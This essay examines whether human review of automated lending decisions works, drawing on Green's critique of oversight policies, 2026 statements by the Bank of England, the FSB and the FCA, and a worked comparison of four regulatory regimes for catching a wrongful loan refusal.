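Most rules on human review assume that a trained person with enough authority will notice a model's mistakes. A lender can test this by planting errors in its reviewers' queues, but regulators mostly recommend such tests rather than require them. Some researchers and officials doubt that reviewers will catch the mistakes, and would put more weight on how a firm approves its systems, how its customers fare, or which of its managers is accountable for the results.

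### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, most of them laws, bills or official guidance. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some let officials overrule the software, and some require meaningful human input. Green concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people can't reliably oversee algorithms in any of these ways.

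He also thinks the rules do harm when oversight fails. If a rule permits a faulty system as long as a person checks it, an agency can adopt the system more easily and has less reason to repair it. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who signed off, even though she didn't choose the system and had no power to fix it.

Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions. The agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and improves people's decisions, and that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green would not allow an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates basic rights, even with a person in charge.

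Green writes about governments, though he says much of his analysis applies elsewhere. His doubts about people's ability apply only partly to lending. The evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* and the suppliers with a slider improved on a model, mainly when they had information the model lacked. His point about false reassurance applies better, because the American insurance commissioners' model bulletin lets insurers cite their reviewers as grounds for lighter controls.

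Blame has not always fallen on the employee in finance. After the Citigroup trader's mistake, the regulators fined the firm for its weak controls.

A financial supervisor could approve each bank's scorecard, though a public vote on every one is hard to imagine. Banks already need a supervisor's permission to calculate their capital with their own risk models. A similar approval for lending decisions could require a lender to show, before launch, how many wrongful refusals its reviewers catch. The lender would have an incentive to run that trial with its best staff and a light caseload, then cut the time per case afterwards, say from ten minutes to two. The approval would therefore have to specify the reviewers' working conditions and lapse if the lender changed them.

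### What central bankers said in 2026

In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, questioned relying on a human in the loop to govern AI. They suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

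The FSB kept human oversight among the twelve sound practices it proposed in June for financial firms that use AI. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists it alongside board oversight, data governance, explainability and performance management. The FSB (2026) also asked whether its practices were flexible enough for newer types of AI.

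Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference in June that relying on a person for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She was discussing agents that trade in financial markets or shop and pay on a customer's behalf. She didn't discuss refused loans, where a person usually has time to review the decision.

Breeden's main worry about trading is that many agents could respond to the same event in the same way and make a fall in prices worse. Even a careful reviewer at one firm could not see this coming. Breeden suggested exploring ideas including using simulated markets to find which features of an agent's design cause herding, building public policy goals into agents' objective functions, and adding switches that could halt trading across a whole market.

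Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a useful way to describe this change. They call a person a gate if the system can't produce a decision without her, and a switch if it runs by itself but she can stop or redirect it. People can also set limits in advance, which may be the only workable method when a system acts too fast for anyone to intervene. Breeden is giving up gates for most agent actions, but her ideas still include switches and limits.

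Requiring a reviewer's signature before a decision takes effect doesn't prove that she was meaningfully involved, because she can sign without reading the file. Limits set in advance on an automated system can't correct a mistaken decision about a particular applicant.

### The Mills Review and the Financial Conduct Authority

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes a range of roles for people, from using AI as a tool to monitoring the results while AI acts continuously within agreed limits. In between, the person and AI plan and act together, AI recommends and the person decides, or AI prepares an action for the person to authorise.

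Mills expects many firms to move along this range, though he thinks few parts of finance will become entirely autonomous. He wants firms to have "a clearer account of what human oversight actually involves". The kind of oversight matters to a refused borrower, because an officer who must authorise each refusal at least receives her file, while one who monitors weekly refusal totals never sees it. Mills adds that consumers will need to be able to understand and challenge AI-driven decisions, so he doesn't treat monitoring as a substitute for their right to object.

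Mills relies on Britain's Senior Managers Regime to assign responsibility inside the firm. The regime makes a named person answerable for each main area of a financial firm. The FCA can fine or ban her if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. No firm told Mills that this model should change, although many were working out how to comply as they automated more. Their support is weak evidence that the regime protects customers, since firms may prefer a familiar rule that lets them choose how to comply.

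Mills also warns that responsibility becomes harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend on outside suppliers. A law-firm article on Mondaq describes a similar problem within firms, where technology, operations, compliance and risk staff each understand part of a system. A senior manager can be formally responsible for a lending model that nobody in the firm understands as a whole.

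In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see approach" and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on who should be accountable for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK financial regulators exposing public to ‘potential serious harm’*. Some members of TheCityUK, which represents financial firms, favoured non-binding examples of how the rules apply, while others wanted the FCA to clarify only well-evidenced problems.

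The FCA published 20 short case studies in October. It warned that adding human review doesn't automatically reduce risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Firms that rely too heavily on manual checks can feel safe while faults in the model or its governance remain. Green raises a similar objection, but the FCA responds by calling for meaningful oversight alongside other controls. It recommends testing outcomes for different kinds of customer, monitoring those outcomes after launch, and defining when staff must escalate a problem.

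The National Law Review reports that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who could challenge it, which left gaps in accountability that were hard to close later. By contrast, The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm that set up an independent ethics panel to assess proposed uses before deployment. This resembles the first stage of Green's proposal, but without the public approval.

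### The moral case for hearing one applicant

Suppose the woman with the £8,000 loan application missed a payment because she was in hospital. Her predicted risk of 9% might be right on average for people with the same recorded history, but some of them missed a payment because they had run out of money. A reviewer who talks to her can find out why she missed hers.

The reviewer also seems to be generalising, about people who have been in hospital, so review can't be justified by saying that people, unlike models, judge each applicant as an individual. A better argument is that review gives the applicant a say in which facts count. The lender chose the model's inputs before she applied, but in a conversation with a reviewer she can raise something the lender never thought to ask about, hear the reviewer's reply, and answer it.

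Green cites Reuben Binns, who co-wrote the ICO's warning about routine agreement, as arguing that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context. He also cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq's doubts about a general right to a human decision. The two positions are compatible because only some decisions need judgement. A reviewer has nothing to weigh when a lender refuses a 17-year-old because the law bars him from borrowing, but does need to use judgement when an applicant missed a payment while in hospital.

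The argument is stronger for governments than for lenders. A government must treat its citizens fairly, and they usually can't take their benefit claims to another government. A refused borrower can apply to other lenders, but if they use the same credit file, they will all see any false entry in it. Mills warns that firms' reliance on similar models and data could also make them behave alike. The borrower would then have little more choice than the benefit claimant.

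It is less clear that the listener has to be human. Software can increasingly read a letter from a hospital or question an applicant by phone, and a lender could let it take the applicant's answers into account. But software can't take responsibility for a refusal. A human reviewer can be required to defend her reasons to the applicant and to her own employer, and she can tell her managers that a rule is unjust. This supports human review only when the reviewer is free to explain her reasons and challenge the rules.

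People also tend to consider algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones, according to research that Green cites. This is a poor reason to require review, because a token reviewer would presumably reassure people just as well.

Hearing people individually also creates unfairness. If two applicants each missed a payment while in hospital but only one is confident enough to phone the lender, only she gets the loan. The lender could reduce this unfairness by making it a rule that staff ask every applicant with an isolated missed payment what happened. Green describes the same tension in public services, where officials must apply the same rules to everyone but also respond to individual circumstances. He sees no objectively correct balance between the two.

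### Cost, delay and inconsistency

At the meetings summarised by the Bank of England (2026), banks and insurers complained that compliance slowed their use of AI. Their main examples were cautious risk teams, data protection assessments, contracts with suppliers, and rules that differ between countries. Participants disagreed about whether the risk teams were too cautious.

Because these delays happen before a system goes into use, they are a stronger argument against Green's prior approval than against a ten-minute review of a refused loan. An insurer that waits six months to launch a better model may overcharge customers in the meantime, while a borrower who waits a day for a reviewer usually loses little.

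Participants also said that they could no longer check the most complex models by understanding how inputs lead to outputs. If a bank's own specialists can't do this, a regulator can hardly expect a loan officer to. The officer may still be useful, because she can phone an applicant's bank about a missed payment without knowing how the model weighed it.

The cost of reviewing individual cases can fall on borrowers. A lender that refuses 400 people a day and spends £25 on each review pays £10,000 a day, some of which it can recover through higher interest rates. On a small loan with a profit margin of £30, a £25 review would use up most of the profit. A rule requiring review of refused applications might therefore lead the lender to stop offering such loans, leaving some borrowers with no loan to apply for.

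Inconsistency is harder to dismiss, because reviewers can differ in strictness, as managers did at the American bank Harding and Vasconcelos studied. Suppose one officer reverses 10% of the refusals she reviews and another reverses 30% of similar ones. Of every 100 refused applicants sent to the stricter officer, 20 miss out on a loan the other would have approved. The lender can find such differences by assigning cases at random and comparing the officers' reversal rates, but the right response might be to make the lenient officer stricter.

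Good reviewers may also become scarcer. The Mondaq article cites a 2025 survey of 312 financial services leaders, about 60% of whom worried that relying too much on AI could hold back employees' critical thinking. Their worry doesn't show that skills have declined, but a loan officer who has only ever approved a model's recommendations will have had little practice assessing borrowers without it.

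### Four regimes and one wrongful refusal

Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a year, 500 of them wrongly. One of the 500 is the woman who applied for £8,000 and whose bank mistakenly reported a missed payment. The table compares what four kinds of regulation would do for her.

| Regime | When it would catch the mistake | Who pays | How to comply cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every refusal | If the reviewer checks the payment with her or her bank | The lender | Rush the reviews |
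| Review on request | If she learns the reason and objects | The lender, plus her time and effort | Give vague reasons and reply slowly |
| Outcome testing | If the same mistake affects many applicants | The lender | Test only broad groups |
| Personal liability of managers | Only if another check finds it | The lender, and the manager if she is fined | Keep thorough paperwork |

Reviewers like Ben, who catch 80% of wrongful refusals, would correct 400 of the 500 if they reviewed every case. At £25 each, the reviews would cost £250,000, or £625 per correction. That is more than a corrected refusal was worth in the earlier loan example, which was £180 to the lender and £200 to the applicant. The reviewers would also reverse about 190 sound refusals. A regulator could still require review of every case on moral grounds, or because some applicants lose far more than £200. But a lender could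 then save £200,000 a year by rushing the reviews at £5 each.

Even a reviewer who isn't rushed may miss the error in the woman's case if they only read the file, because a missed payment recorded by mistake looks just like a real one.

Review on request uses what the woman knows. At the complaint rates in the earlier example (half of the wrongly refused applicants and 5% of the others), the reviewers handle 725 cases and correct 200 refusals, which lowers the cost per correction to about £91. If only one in ten of the wrongly refused applicants asks, the reviewers correct just 40 refusals. A lender can discourage requests with long forms and uninformative letters, and its records will still show that it reviewed every case it received. A regulator would have to read the refusal letters and try the complaints process to notice this.

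Outcome testing works better for mistakes that repeat. Suppose 2,000 of the lender's applicants use the woman's bank, and the lender normally refuses 40% of them, or about 800. If false entries led to 120 extra refusals, the increase would be too large to blame on chance. If they led to only 20, the lender would probably overlook them, because more than a third of the time chance alone would shift the total by 20 or more. The lender would also have to think to sort its refusals by bank. If it compared only men with women and young applicants with old, it could miss the problem and report a clean result.

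When a test finds a fault, the lender can correct it for everyone, including people who would never have complained. The test covers refusals by people as well as by software, so it can expose an unusually strict officer. Much of the cost is fixed, which suits large lenders better than small ones. But a test soon goes out of date if the model keeps changing, and it can't show which refused applicants would have repaid. A regulator that replaced individual review with outcome testing would leave the woman without a remedy unless many other people had the same problem.

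Personal liability changes how hard a firm looks for mistakes. Suppose rushed reviews save a lender £200,000 a year and add £10,000 to the responsible manager's bonus. A £400,000 fine on the lender would outweigh its saving only if the chance of a fine were above 50%, but an £80,000 fine on the manager would outweigh her bonus if the chance were above 12.5%, and she would also risk her career. The Prudential Regulation Authority imposed a fine of about that size in 2023, when it fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620 over his supervision of a supplier during a failed move to new computer systems.

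That failure was obvious because it disrupted service for large numbers of customers, whereas wrongful refusals are scattered and mostly hidden. A manager who fears a fine may also put more effort into documenting that she acted reasonably than into finding the mistakes. Such documents can be weak evidence that controls work, as Knight Capital's certified review of its own controls showed.

The FCA could ask for better evidence of reasonable steps, such as reviewers' results on planted errors and a breakdown of refusals chosen by someone outside the lending team. Senior managers would then have a personal reason to approve checks that cost their firm money. But the October examples create no new requirements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking*, 2026), so managers still have to judge for themselves how much checking is enough.
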